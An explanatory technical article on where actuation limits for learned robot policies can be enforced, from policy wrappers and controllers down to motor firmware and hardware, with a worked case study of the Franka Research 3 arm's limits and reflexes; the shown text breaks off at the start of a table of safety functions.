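# Where Robot Actuation Limits Are Enforced: Policy Wrapper, Controller, Firmware or Hardware

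## Four places to put a limit between a learned policy and a motor

An actuation limit restricts how much torque a robot's joint may produce, how fast or how far the joint may move, or how hard the arm may press on whatever it touches. These limits are harder to place when a learned policy drives the robot. A learned policy is a program, usually a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error, that turns camera images and joint readings into actions. Nobody can list in advance every action it will output, so something outside the policy has to limit them.

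A limit between a learned policy and a motor can go in four places. A policy wrapper is code around the policy, in the same program, that clips or rejects an action before sending it on. The real-time controller is the loop that turns targets into motor torques, often 1,000 times a second. Firmware is the program stored in a motor drive or on a safety board, and it runs separately from the user's computer. The fourth place, below all the code, is the arm's hardware: its motor, gears, end stops and links. An engineer can cap the elbow at 20 newton-metres in any of these places. The choice determines which faults the cap still works after, how much it reduces performance, and how often it stops the robot needlessly.

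### One command on its way to the arm

*Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) gives rates of 10 to 50 decisions a second for learned policies and 500 to 1,000 Hz for the feedback loops beneath them. Because of this gap, policies send target positions or velocities and leave the torques to a faster loop. Perception can keep a policy at the slow end of its range. In *SILO* (2026), a study of cable routing, the policy ran at 10 Hz to match its vision pipeline. If a robot's forearm is half a metre long and turns about the elbow at 1 radian per second, the hand moves at 0.5 m/s, so it travels 5 cm between decisions at 10 Hz and 1 cm at 50 Hz.

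The wrapper runs at the policy's rate and can use the policy's inputs, including the images and the instruction. It can keep targets inside a workspace, cap the step from one target to the next, or slow the arm when a person comes near. It does nothing between steps, and even a fast wrapper may act on old sensor data. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned safety filter on a humanoid robot. The filter ran at 50 Hz, but laser scans arrived at 10 Hz and the filter reused each one until the next, so five decisions in a row could use the same scan. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 15 cm between scans. Because the filter is learned, it also has no formal guarantee.

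Next the controller computes a torque, usually with a law that imitates a spring and a damper:

τ = k_p(q_d − q) + k_d(q̇_d − q̇) + τ_ff

Here q_d is the target angle and q the measured one, the dotted terms are the matching speeds, k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping, and τ_ff an added torque that compensates for gravity and similar loads. Under this law, capping the step size in the wrapper does not by itself cap the force. If the wrapper caps each step at 0.1 radian and the arm comes to rest against a table, the spring term commands 4 newton-metres at a stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, and 40 newton-metres at a stiffness of 400. A torque limit is easier to enforce in the controller, which calculates the torque directly. *Tune to Learn* (2026) gives a typical arrangement in which a 1 kHz loop clamps each torque and lets it change by at most 990 newton-metres per second, just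 under 1 newton-metre per cycle. In one cycle, a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels half a millimetre. The controller uses joint angles, speeds and measured or estimated torques, and with a model of the arm it can also calculate the speed of the hand. It normally receives no images or description of the task.

The command then reaches the motor drive. Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AthenaZero*, documented the whole chain on a two-armed robot built to throw and catch baseballs. Its host computer clips positions, speeds and torques at 1 kHz and sends them over a bus with a round trip of about 650 microseconds. The drives run the spring-and-damper law at 4 kHz and an inner current loop at 16 kHz. Torque is nearly proportional to current in these motors, so limiting current in the drive limits torque within a fraction of a millisecond. A drive measures its own motor's current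 and angle, and it can detect when messages stop arriving. A drive that serves one joint and receives no data about the others can limit the torque at the elbow but not the force at the hand, which depends on the pose of the whole arm. The division between controller and firmware also varies between robots. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), on a jumping bicycle robot, reports a 50 Hz policy over joint loops that run at 8 kHz.

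Gears and links impose limits without code. A gear ratio of N divides the motor's speed by N, multiplies its torque by N, and multiplies the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by N². The same rotor therefore feels a hundred times heavier behind a 100:1 gear than behind a 10:1 gear. Real arms differ by less, because a joint with little gearing needs a bigger motor for the same torque. Still, Morgan and colleagues calculated that rotor inertia more than doubles the mass a person would feel at the wrist of commercial arms geared at 80:1 or above. Physical inertia largely determines the initial impact in a collision, because a controller can respond to a contact force only after measuring it. End stops limit travel, and the size of the motor limits torque. But a mechanical limit is the same for every task, and lightness has drawbacks. The baseball robot, for example, is less stiff and cannot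 hold a heavy load indefinitely.

### Setting a limit, checking it, acting on it

An engineer who says that a limit "is in the controller" may mean that the controller stores the number, makes the comparison, or carries out the response. Different layers can do these three jobs. For example, a researcher may type a speed limit of 0.25 m/s into a file on a workstation, the controller may compare the measured speed with it every millisecond, and the drives may do the braking. This limit still works if the policy crashes, but if the researcher misplaces the decimal point in the file, the controller will enforce 2.5 m/s instead.

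Industrial practice therefore protects the stored limit as well as the check that enforces it. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace-safety agency, suggests comparing checksums of the safety parameters as a quick way to find out whether anyone has changed them since the last inspection. It also states that when safety depends on a robot's speed, a separate function needs to monitor that speed, since programming a slow movement does not prevent a faster one.

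A system can enforce a limit by changing the command or stopping the robot. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) shows both on the same seven-joint arm, run by a policy trained without safety constraints. The policy alone drove a joint past its limit, and the arm's hardware protection shut it down. When a filter corrected the commands at 1 kHz, the arm stayed within its limits. Correcting commands lets the work continue, though it can also hide the fact that a policy keeps issuing bad ones. The shutdown ended the run, but it did not depend on the filter being correct.

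That last property, independence, means that a fault in the thing being limited cannot also disable the limit. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines a policy-independent barrier as one whose actuation does not rely on the learned policy, and proposes measuring the share of critical hazards that have one. This is a useful minimum, but a filter on the policy's own computer can meet it and still fail when that computer fails. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that two processes on one machine are both exposed to a kernel failure, a power cut or a shortage of resources. Any claim that a limit is independent therefore has to specify which faults it is independent of.

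Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) are just as strict about ordinary machines in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a German guide to the standard ISO 13849-1. They write that duplicate software on a single set of hardware will generally not tolerate a hardware failure. The same reasoning applies to a watchdog, a timer that puts the robot in a safe state when expected messages stop. The part that checks whether the supervised channel is healthy must normally be outside that channel.

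### Five kinds of fault

A command can arrive on time, in the right format and within every range, and still be wrong. For example, it might make the robot swing left when someone is standing there. This fault is the most specific to learned policies. Only a layer with information about the surroundings can detect it. The layers below can only limit the speed and force with which the robot moves.

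A process that crashes or runs late can leave the robot without a new command. A stall is arguably the worst case, because a separate heartbeat thread may keep reporting that the program is healthy after its main work has frozen. The design in *Physical AI* gives every command an expiry time and renews the robot's permission to move only after a completed monitoring cycle. A robot that repeats an old position target comes to rest there, but one that repeats an old velocity keeps moving, and at 0.5 m/s a half-second hang carries the hand 25 cm. A timeout in the motor itself can stop this motion sooner.

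Messages between working computers can also go wrong. Hauke and colleagues describe a fault model for safety-related networks that includes repetition, loss, insertion, wrong order, corruption and delay. Sequence numbers, timestamps and checksums expose these faults if the receiver checks them.

A wrong sensor reading or model can defeat any limit that relies on it, whichever layer enforces the limit. Estimating torque from current, for example, requires a constant for each motor. Morgan and colleagues measured 0.099 newton-metres per ampere on a motor with a nominal figure of 0.115, and found manufacturers' figures routinely 15 to 20% too high. This error is harmless for a torque limit because the motor produces less torque than the drive calculates. An error in the other direction would let the motor exceed its limit without any alarm.

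The remaining fault is a wrong setting, such as a threshold in the wrong units, a tool weight nobody updated, or a stiffness left over from another experiment. In wiping tests by Yang and colleagues, a strategy of pressing into the surface succeeded 80 to 90% of the time at low stiffness but overloaded the contact at high stiffness.

### Stopping, and what counts as safe

The machine standard IEC 60204-1 defines three types of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains for robot arms. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on so that work can resume quickly. The categories differ in how much equipment must still work. Category 0 needs little more than a switch that opens, plus brakes to keep the arm from falling. Category 1 needs working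 drives while the robot brakes. Category 2 needs them throughout the standstill as well, so it is poorly suited to handling a faulty drive.

The safe state, meaning the harmless condition a robot should enter after a fault, depends on the robot, so cutting the power is not always safe. A moving base can brake. A gripper with a load may have to keep squeezing, and a joint that carries weight may need controlled braking, as *Physical AI* notes. It adds that holding a load uses energy and heats the motor, so the robot cannot do it indefinitely. Backdrivable joints, which a person can push against the motor with little force, will sink under gravity when the torque disappears unless a brake catches them. Finding a safe state is even harder for two-legged robots, which fall over if they lose power while walking. When the filter in *FAITH* finds no action that it predicts to be safe, it steers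 towards the least predicted harm. In the demonstrations, the humanoid fell away from the boxes it was meant to protect.

### How reliable is the limit itself?

A limit can itself fail. A safety function is a protective machine function whose reliability has been assessed under a functional-safety standard. Under DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, an integrator measuring how hard a robot hits may not rely on a force or speed limit unless it is a safety function. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by Performance Level (PL), from a to e, each with a band for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Hauke and colleagues give the bands as follows.

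| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The weak end of PL d corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous running. This is an average over many machines, not a guarantee for any single one. It depends on the structure of the circuit, the reliability of its parts, the share of failures that built-in tests detect, and precautions against one cause disabling several parts together. The current edition, ISO (2023), still uses these factors.

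The standard calls the structure a "Category", which is unrelated to stop categories, as Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* warns. In Category 3, no single fault may remove the safety function, and builders usually achieve this with two channels. A speed limit, for example, might use two angle sensors on the joint, two processors and two switches in the power supply. If one sensor sticks, its processor calculates a speed of zero and does nothing. The other processor still measures the overspeed and opens its own switch, and comparing the two channels should reveal the fault. Category 3 requires fault detection only where reasonably practicable, so undetected faults can accumulate until the safety function is lost, which Category 4 does not allow.

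Two channels help only if they fail independently. Hauke and colleagues estimate that redundancy loses nearly all its benefit once a tenth of a channel's dangerous failures come from causes that affect both, such as overheating or electrical interference. A Performance Level also does not show that the limit is set correctly. A PL d speed monitor set to 2.5 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s will allow ten times the intended speed, however reliable it is.

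Lower layers can be made to survive more faults, but they have less information about what the robot is doing. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot screwing a cap onto a vial. The robot should meet resistance while tightening the cap, but the same resistance before the threads engage may indicate a fault. A wrapper with access to the task phase can apply a different threshold in each case. A motor drive with one fixed threshold must either let the jammed cap through or stop on good ones. But if the policy's program hangs halfway through the twist, only the drive's threshold still works.

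## Limits written in the learning code

A policy wrapper has access to the task and needs no extra hardware, and researchers can change it between runs. Some checks make sense only there. In *CoEvolve* (2026), a study of humanoids run by self-improving code, two robots carry a load together, and the program checks a height before they let go. In one run it measured 0.459 m, above the 0.45 m limit, so the robots kept hold. A motor drive doesn't have the data to make that decision.

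This layer is also the only one that has access to the instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction, and they still completed a task in 2.5% to 94% of episodes, depending on the policy. The simplest remedy is a rule in the wrapper that holds the robot still while the instruction field is empty. When applied to the recorded episodes, this rule prevented the robot from starting on an empty instruction every time. But it let through "do something" and "xxx", because it checks only for text, which does not prove that anyone wants the robot to move.

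Users sometimes have to set limits in the learning code because they cannot modify the robot's built-in controller. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained one walking policy on 817 simulated bodies. To try the policy on a real robot dog with a restricted knee, the researchers used a Unitree Go2, whose built-in joint controller accepts target angles but could not be modified. They limited one rear knee to 20% of its normal range in the 50 Hz loop that sent the targets from a laptop. The code moved any target outside the range to the nearest bound. If the measured angle still left the range, the code also raised the joint's stiffness to 60 and its damping to 1 until the knee returned.

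Assuming the usual units of newton-metres per radian, that stiffness resists with 6 newton-metres when the knee is 0.1 radian out of range. A mechanical end stop would resist far more, so a hard landing could push the knee past this limit. That hardly mattered here because the aim was to imitate a different body, and the dog walked with a stable limp. For safety, the team also capped the requested walking speed at 0.8 m/s for the dog and 0.5 m/s for an H1 humanoid, but a robot may still walk faster than requested.

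### Teaching the policy its limits

A lab can also build a limit into training by deducting reward whenever the simulated robot exceeds it. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, used this method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to get up off the floor. Under a first policy, trained with weak penalties, the simulated robot got up in less than a second, with a motion too violent for the real machine. The team slowed the motion to eight seconds and trained a second policy to imitate it under heavy penalties on torque, joint angle and jerky actions. In simulation, a measure of how jerky the actions were fell from 13.7 to 0.56. The second policy got the real robot up in 78.3% of trials across six surfaces, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's routine. When the team applied all the penalties from the start, the policy never learned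 to get up.

Penalties change what a policy tends to do, but they do not check its next command. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* reports results from an H1 humanoid running a walking policy whose training had ended episodes early when the policy broke a limit. On the real robot, that policy still broke limits about ten times a second.

### Clamping the torque

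The simplest run-time check is a clamp. *Tune to Learn* uses one on a Franka Research 3 arm. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint every 20 milliseconds, and a 1 kHz loop clamps the torques. The loop limits the rate of torque change to 990 newton-metres per second, just under the 1,000 at which the arm itself aborts. If a new target requires 40 newton-metres more torque, the full increase takes about 40 milliseconds, by which time the policy has issued two more targets. The clamp slows the torque change and lets the run continue, whereas the arm's own check would have ended it.

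The team relied on this clamp when they chose which policies to deploy. In simulation, they preferred policies that never exceeded the position, speed and torque limits, but they accepted some excess in torque rate because the real robot would smooth that out. The paper calls the rate limit a "hardware safety layer", but it also says that the control loop applies the limit before the command reaches the robot. A bug in that loop could therefore remove the limit.

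A clamp also lets through any command within its range. The team tested its policies at many combinations of stiffness and damping, and at a policy rate of 100 Hz the arm shook in 21.8% of cases, even with the clamps in place. The loop was stable under smooth commands. The arm shook because the policy reacted to its small movements and the controller then reacted to the policy. At 10 Hz, the share fell to 5%.

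Stiffness and damping do some of a limit's work here. For a simplified single joint, the paper proves that random errors of variance σ² in the policy's targets produce position errors of variance

σ²k_p / (2k_d)

so quadrupling the stiffness at the same damping doubles the typical deviation. In a simulated block-stacking task, policies that imitated demonstrations succeeded 85% of the time with soft, heavily damped settings and 39% with the others. Soft settings reduce the effect of a policy's mistakes before any clamp has to act, although they give no hard bound.

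### Solving for the nearest allowed command

A torque clamp will allow full torque towards an end stop one degree away, because it ignores where the joint is. A safety filter can take all the limits into account together. Acc-CBF-QP, the filter in *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle. The unknowns are the joint accelerations q̈. In the version that worked best on the humanoid, the filter

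minimises ‖M q̈ + h − τ_policy‖²

subject to limits on torque, joint speed, joint position and the distance between the robot's own links. M is the robot's inertia matrix, and h collects gravity, the effects of speed and an estimate of outside forces. The expression M q̈ + h is therefore the torque needed for a given acceleration, and the filter looks for the allowed torque closest to the policy's. If the policy's torque breaks no limit, the filter leaves it alone.

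The speed and position limits take the form of control barrier functions, which are conditions that tighten as the robot approaches the edge of what is allowed. For a maximum speed v_max and a maximum angle q_max they are

q̈ ≤ λ(v_max − q̇)

q̈ ≤ −λq̇ + (λ²/4ζ²)(q_max − q)

where λ sets how late the filter may brake and ζ, which is at least 1, sets how gradual the approach is. Suppose λ is 20 per second and ζ is 1. A joint 0.1 radian from the end of its range and moving towards it at 0.5 radians per second may not speed up any further. At 1 radian per second it must slow down, by at least 10 radians per second squared. These conditions are all linear in q̈, which makes the problem quick to solve. On the 19-joint H1 a cycle of calculation took 0.35 milliseconds on average, out of 2.5 available.

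On a Kinova arm, the filter barely affected performance. When the arm moved back and forth between two points 20 cm apart with the filter on, its path stayed within half a millimetre of its normal path. The H1 humanoid was a harder test. The table gives violations per second on the real robot for the policy alone and for two versions of the filter. One version stays close to the policy's torque, and the other stays close to the acceleration that torque would cause.

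| Limit broken | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% in the better version, but nearly all of the reduction was in torque violations, which a plain clamp should also remove. A filter should be more useful for joint speed, where one version reduced violations by about a quarter compared with the unfiltered policy and the other increased them. Each run lasted about a minute, so chance may explain part of the difference.

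Neither version had any violations in simulation, which suggests that the problem lies in the model of the robot. The manufacturer's description misstated the H1's mass by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight. The team corrected what it could and estimated the remaining forces from the robot's motion, but this estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. The paper's guarantee allows for such errors. If the model mispredicts acceleration by at most δ, a joint can exceed its speed limit by up to δ/λ. With λ at 20, an error of 10 radians per second squared allows an excess of up to 0.5 radians per second.

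The H1 adds a dependence of its own. It accepts position targets and no direct torques, so the filter has to send the target that will produce the torque it wants:

q_cmd = q + (τ + k_d q̇)/k_p

This works only if the motor controller uses the same stiffness and damping as the formula.

The optimisation problem may also have no solution. A joint moving fast towards the end of its range can need more braking torque than the torque limit allows, and then no acceleration satisfies both limits. On simulated uneven ground, the rate of such failures was about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. As fallbacks, the team tried damping every joint and, separately, passing on the policy's torque with only a clamp. Neither preserves the guarantee, and neither detectably changed how long the robot stayed up.

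On a humanoid, the filter mostly protects the machine. In a simulated test at high walking speed, every run without the filter ended when the robot exceeded a joint limit or hit itself, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the runs lasted about 3 seconds and all ended in a fall, which is better for the gearboxes but hardly safer for a person standing next to the robot.

Stopping a humanoid early is not simple either. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains one policy to bring the robot to rest and a separate estimator to predict whether a stop is still feasible. A wrapper could use this estimate to intervene while the robot can still stop, but it would then depend on two more learned programs.

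### Bounding the error in the fast loop

When an arm touches something, the main danger is a target beyond the surface, because the controller's spring term turns the distance to the target into force. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training arms by trial and error on real hardware, runs a 10 Hz policy above a 1 kHz controller, so one bad target affects 100 controller cycles. Lower stiffness would have reduced the force but also the accuracy. A force sensor would have added noise and calibration work, and a force threshold does not specify how the arm should move once the threshold is reached. *SERL* instead limits e, the gap between the target and the measured position, so that |e| ≤ Δ. When the policy's target is further away than Δ, the controller follows a substitute target at distance Δ.

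The force from the spring and damper then has an upper bound:

F ≤ k_pΔ + 2k_dΔf

where f is the controller's frequency. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a Δ of 1 cm, the spring term is 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 newtons, about the weight of a 2 kg bag of flour. The damping term covers a worst case in which the gap flips from one extreme to the other within a single cycle. At a damping of 80 newton-seconds per metre and 1,000 cycles a second it comes to 1,600 newtons. An arm pressing steadily on a table gets nowhere near this, since its gap is constant and the damping force is zero. So 20 newtons is a fair figure for steady pressing, but the formula does not guarantee it at every instant. Nor does the bound cover the first impact.

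Luo and colleagues decided against clipping the policy's own steps to Δ because delicate parts such as circuit-board pins can require a Δ of micrometres. If Δ were 10 micrometres, a policy limited to steps of that size at 10 Hz would need 10,000 steps, or nearly 17 minutes, to cover the last 10 cm to the board. The fast loop instead applies Δ every millisecond, measured from the arm's current position. The substitute target can therefore advance up to 100 times as far in one policy step, and the approach takes about 10 seconds. When the board stops the arm, the substitute target also stops, and the spring force stays at its bound. With this controller, Luo and colleagues trained a policy in 20 minutes to insert a circuit-board component, and it succeeded in all 100 test trials.

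The lab also writes this bound, but it acts below the policy and holds even if the policy's output is not sensible. The force it allows depends on the stiffness setting. At 4,000 N/m, the same Δ allows a steady 40 newtons.

### How limits in the learning code fail

Many policies output a small movement at each step, so the natural limit in a wrapper is a distance per step. A clip of 2 cm per step gives a top speed of 0.2 m/s if the loop runs at 10 Hz. If somebody later runs the loop at 50 Hz, the same clip allows 1 m/s, and the moving arm can carry 25 times the kinetic energy, but a reviewer looking at the clip would see nothing wrong. Labs do change this rate. *Tune to Learn* covered 10 to 100 Hz on one arm, where a 2 cm clip would allow 0.2 to 2 m/s. It is safer to store a speed limit and multiply it by the time since the last step. That time needs a cap too, because otherwise a half-second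 pause at a limit of 0.2 m/s would allow a 10 cm jump in the next step.

Where the step starts matters just as much for the force. *Tune to Learn* describes two conventions, in which the code adds the step either to the arm's measured position or to the previous target. Adding it to the previous target lets a blocked arm build up force even though every step is within the clip limit. If the policy keeps commanding 2 cm steps at 10 Hz, the target is 20 cm past the obstacle after one second, and a stiffness of 2,000 N/m produces 400 newtons. The force is only 40 newtons if the code adds each step to the measured position, because the target is then never more than 2 cm ahead of the arm.

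A wrapper may act on old data even when its sensors are fast, because many policies produce a batch of actions from one set of images and carry out several before using new ones. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes the scene while the policy is working, found that six policies carried out a median of two to seven actions on outdated observations. At 10 Hz, seven actions take 0.7 seconds. Using new images more often can lower the success rate. One of the policies, π0.5, succeeded in 80% of unchanged scenes when it used new images after every eight actions and in 74% when it did so after every two. A wrapper that checks each batch only when it arrives has the same delay as the policy, so the wrapper needs its own fresh images.

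When the program stalls, its last command may stay in force. An old position target can leave the arm pressing against whatever is in the way. An old torque is more dangerous than an old velocity because it can make the arm accelerate. If the last command leaves a net torque of 5 N·m on a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m², the joint accelerates at 10 rad/s². Starting from rest, it turns 1.25 radians in half a second and reaches 5 rad/s, so the end of a half-metre forearm is moving at 2.5 m/s. The wrapper cannot intervene because it has stalled with the policy. Luo and colleagues removed one cause of such delays by running training separately from the code that chooses actions.

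A stop command from this layer can also fail while every program is running. In a test in *CoEvolve*, two humanoids had to carry a load 25 cm, and the program sent both an idle command when the load had moved 19 cm. It sent the commands in under a millisecond, and the lower-level software picked them up within about 14 milliseconds. Both robots then travelled another 48 cm. Their internal motion targets had kept advancing while the command stayed at idle, and the program had no way to enforce the stop. This was a single run, and the study could not determine the cause.

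A wrapper only limits programs that use it, so a calibration script or joystick program that opens its own connection to the controller bypasses it. In a package like SERL, a clip in the environment wrapper would apply to the policy and to any other program that moves the arm through that wrapper. The bound on the setpoint error also applies to scripts that send targets straight to the controller, but not to a script that starts its own controller.

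## Franka Research 3: limits spread over three levels of one arm

The Franka Research 3 (FR3) is a seven-joint arm with a torque sensor in every joint. Its maker, Franka Robotics of Munich, sells it for research and development, and *Tune to Learn* tested its policies on one. To run its own code, a lab connects a Linux workstation to the arm's control unit through the Franka Control Interface (FCI). The workstation can then send a command every millisecond, according to Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2026). Each command specifies joint torques, joint positions or speeds, or the position or speed of the hand.

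Three levels of limits apply to these commands. A software library on the workstation can smooth them, the control unit checks them and can abort the motion, and a separate set of safety functions monitors the arm's position and speed. Only the safety functions have been assessed for reliability, and none of them measures force.

### The rate limiter in the client library

The workstation's program sends its commands through libfranka, an open-source C++ library with an optional rate limiter. For torque commands, the limiter caps how fast the torque changes. For position or speed commands, it caps the speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Franka Robotics' *Program Listing for File rate_limiting.h* (2023) sets the torque-rate cap at 999.999 newton-metres per second, just below the 1,000 at which the control unit aborts. If a program commands 1.5 newton-metres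 more than it did a millisecond ago, the limiter sends about 1 newton-metre of the increase now and the rest in the next cycle.

According to Franka Robotics' *CHANGELOG*, the limiter was turned on by default in version 0.4.0 (June 2018) and has been off by default since version 0.10.0 (September 2022). It is off by default in all nine forms of the control call listed on the library's reference page, Franka Robotics' *Class Robot*, which cover torques alone, each of the four kinds of motion command, and torques combined with each of those four. Newer calls, which let the user's program run its own loop, have no setting for the limiter. The user guide, Franka Robotics' *libfranka*, still describes it as on by default, so a researcher who trusts the guide may be working without it.

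The company intends the limiter to help with lost network packets, and recommends switching it off when testing a new control loop. Capping a rough signal can make the arm unstable, because the torque arrives later than the user's controller expects. The limiter also can't prevent every abort, because it doesn't check the joint speeds that result from a hand command. When the arm is almost straight, even a modest hand speed can require a joint to move very fast.

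A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 100 Hz smooths the commands by default, but it doesn't enforce any limit. A filter of this kind lets through roughly 40% of a sudden step in the first millisecond, so a jump of 10 newton-metres still begins with a step of about 4, four times what the control unit accepts. The control call also rejects any torque or motion command that is infinite or not a number, and the user doesn't have to switch this check on. It is more useful than the filter for neural networks, which can output such values after a numerical error.

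All of this runs inside the user's program and stops when that program stops. In torque mode, the limiter does not cap the torque itself.

### What the control unit adjusts and what it aborts

The control unit checks every command again, whether or not the library has changed it. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* separates recommended conditions from necessary ones. If a trajectory breaks a recommended condition, the control unit adjusts the trajectory and the arm keeps moving, though not exactly as commanded. If it breaks a necessary condition, the control unit aborts the motion immediately. As a result, an action in a policy's training data may differ from the movement the arm made.

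The FR3's main joint limits are as follows.

| Quantity | Joints 1 to 4 | Joints 5 and 7 | Joint 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (rad/s) | 2.62 | 5.26 | 4.18 |
| Acceleration (rad/s²) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Jerk (rad/s³) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Torque (N·m) | 87 | 12 | 12 |
| Torque rate (N·m/s) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The necessary conditions depend on the kind of command. A program that sends joint positions or speeds must stay within the limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. For a program that sends torques, the only necessary condition is the limit on torque rate. The specification gives the maximum torques as properties of the robot, but doesn't list them among the conditions for a torque command.

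The position checks are strict because the control unit calculates speed from successive targets one millisecond apart. If a policy running at 10 Hz moves the target for joint 1 by 0.05 radian in one jump, the calculated speed is 50 radians per second, 19 times the limit, and the motion aborts. From a standstill, the jerk limit allows a first step of only 5,000 × 0.001³ radian, or five millionths of a radian. The user's program therefore has to divide the movement to each policy target into many tiny steps.

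The torque check is far looser. It limits how fast torque can change, which prevents sudden jolts but allows large torques. At 1,000 newton-metres per second, joint 1 can go from zero to its full 87 newton-metres in 87 milliseconds, and a wrist joint can reach its full 12 newton-metres in 12 milliseconds. A policy running at 10 Hz issues a command every 100 milliseconds, so one bad command can produce full torque.

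### Joint 1 near the end of its travel

The speed limits in the table are the highest that ever apply. Near the end of a joint's travel, the control unit allows less, so that the joint still has room to brake. For joint 1 moving in the positive direction, the limit in radians per second is

q̇_max = min(2.62, max(0, −0.6599 + √(2 × 6.0 × (2.9007 − q))))

where q is the joint's angle in radians, 2.9007 is the end of its range and 6.0 is the braking rate that the formula assumes, in radians per second squared. The square root is the highest speed from which the joint could stop in the distance left at that rate. Subtracting 0.6599 adds a margin.

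At 2.70 radians, the joint is 0.2007 radian from the end of its range. The square root is √2.408, or 1.552, and subtracting 0.660 gives a speed limit of 0.89 radians per second instead of 2.62. Braking from 0.89 at the assumed rate takes 0.066 radian, a third of the distance available. Braking from 2.62 would take 0.57 radian, so the joint would hit the end of its range. Full speed is allowed up to about 2.00 radians. Beyond 2.86 radians, the joint may not move closer to the end but may still move away at full speed.

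This limit depends only on the joint's angle and direction, so it applies the same way to every task and can stop a robot that is doing nothing dangerous. In Fraunhofer's *Joint velocity violation when at joint limits*, a developer reports such stops when an operator steers the arm remotely. The software had scaled the operator's commands to fixed acceleration and jerk limits without accounting for each joint's position. Franka Robotics suggests simpler fixed limits for programs that don't use the formula. For joint 1, the suggested limit is 2 radians per second within 2.3476 radians of centre. At the edge of that range, the formula allows only 1.92 radians per second, so a program still moving at the suggested speed there would exceed the limit.

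The speed limits also change between software versions. An older formula in the library limits joint 1 to about 0.47 radians per second at 2.70 radians, because it assumes a narrower joint range. The company widened the range with system image 5.9, a release of the arm's own software, and marked the old formula as deprecated. A program that still uses it limits joint 1 to about half the speed the arm allows at that position.

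### Reflexes for contact, power and lost messages

The control unit also triggers automatic stops, called reflexes, when a measured or commanded value crosses a threshold. Franka Robotics' *Struct Errors* lists these reflexes among 41 error flags, which also cover excessive joint speed, a torque sensor outside its range and detected instability.

The control unit detects contact by estimating the external torque on each joint and the external force on the hand, using the joint torque sensors and a model of the arm. It reports a contact above a lower threshold and stops the arm above an upper one. The user's program sets both thresholds. An example program in the operating manual uses 20 newton-metres for the first two joints, falling to 12 for the last, and 20 newtons for the force on the hand. These values suit an arm moving through free space. Franka Robotics tells users to raise the thresholds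 for work that involves contact, since gripping an object or pressing on a surface would otherwise stop the arm, so the protection is weaker during that work.

The estimate also depends on a correct description of the tool and load. If that description omits a 1 kg tool held 0.8 m from joint 2, gravity adds about 8 newton-metres of unexplained torque, or 40% of the example threshold. A push in the same direction then trips the reflex early, while a push in the opposite direction has to be about 8 newton-metres stronger to trip it. Fast acceleration also distorts the estimate and can stop the arm when it has touched nothing.

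The power reflex stops the control loop if the commanded values would exceed the arm's power limit. There is also a check for self-collision, but Franka Robotics warns that the arm may still hit itself if it is driven against itself at full speed in torque mode. A release note in Franka Robotics' *Working with Franka Research 3 and AI Companion* lists a fix that makes this check work under external torque control.

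The communication reflex is a watchdog. If no packet arrives for 20 cycles, or 20 milliseconds, the control unit stops the motion. Until then, it assumes constant acceleration for a motion command or holds the last torque for a torque command. In the earlier example, a stale torque brought a joint to 5 radians per second in half a second. In 20 milliseconds, the same torque would bring the joint to only 0.2 radians per second and turn it 0.002 radians. The reflex is a large improvement on a watchdog in the policy's program, and it works even if the workstation loses power.

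A frozen policy may not trip the watchdog, because many labs run the policy in one process and the 1,000 Hz loop in another, and the fast loop can keep sending commands based on the policy's last output. The lab has to add its own timeout between the two processes. A connection that drops only a few packets at a time may also never trip the watchdog, though it can cause aborts for sudden changes that the user's program never commanded.

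Version 0.18.0 of the library caused some needless stops. It stored the robot's state in lower-precision numbers, and the control unit sometimes aborted for torque jumps that hadn't happened. Version 0.20.0 restored the higher precision.

After most stops, the user's program can clear the error and continue without anyone touching the robot, though the guide advises checking first that the error isn't critical. Automatic recovery is convenient for overnight training, but if the program clears every error, a policy that was pressing on something when the reflex stopped the robot may start pressing again. Franka Robotics states that these monitors conform to no safety standard and do not guarantee the user's safety. They are meant to help researchers develop their control code.

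### The safety functions and the locking bolts

Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026), in its June 2026 edition, sets out the functions with an assessed reliability.

| Function | What it does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
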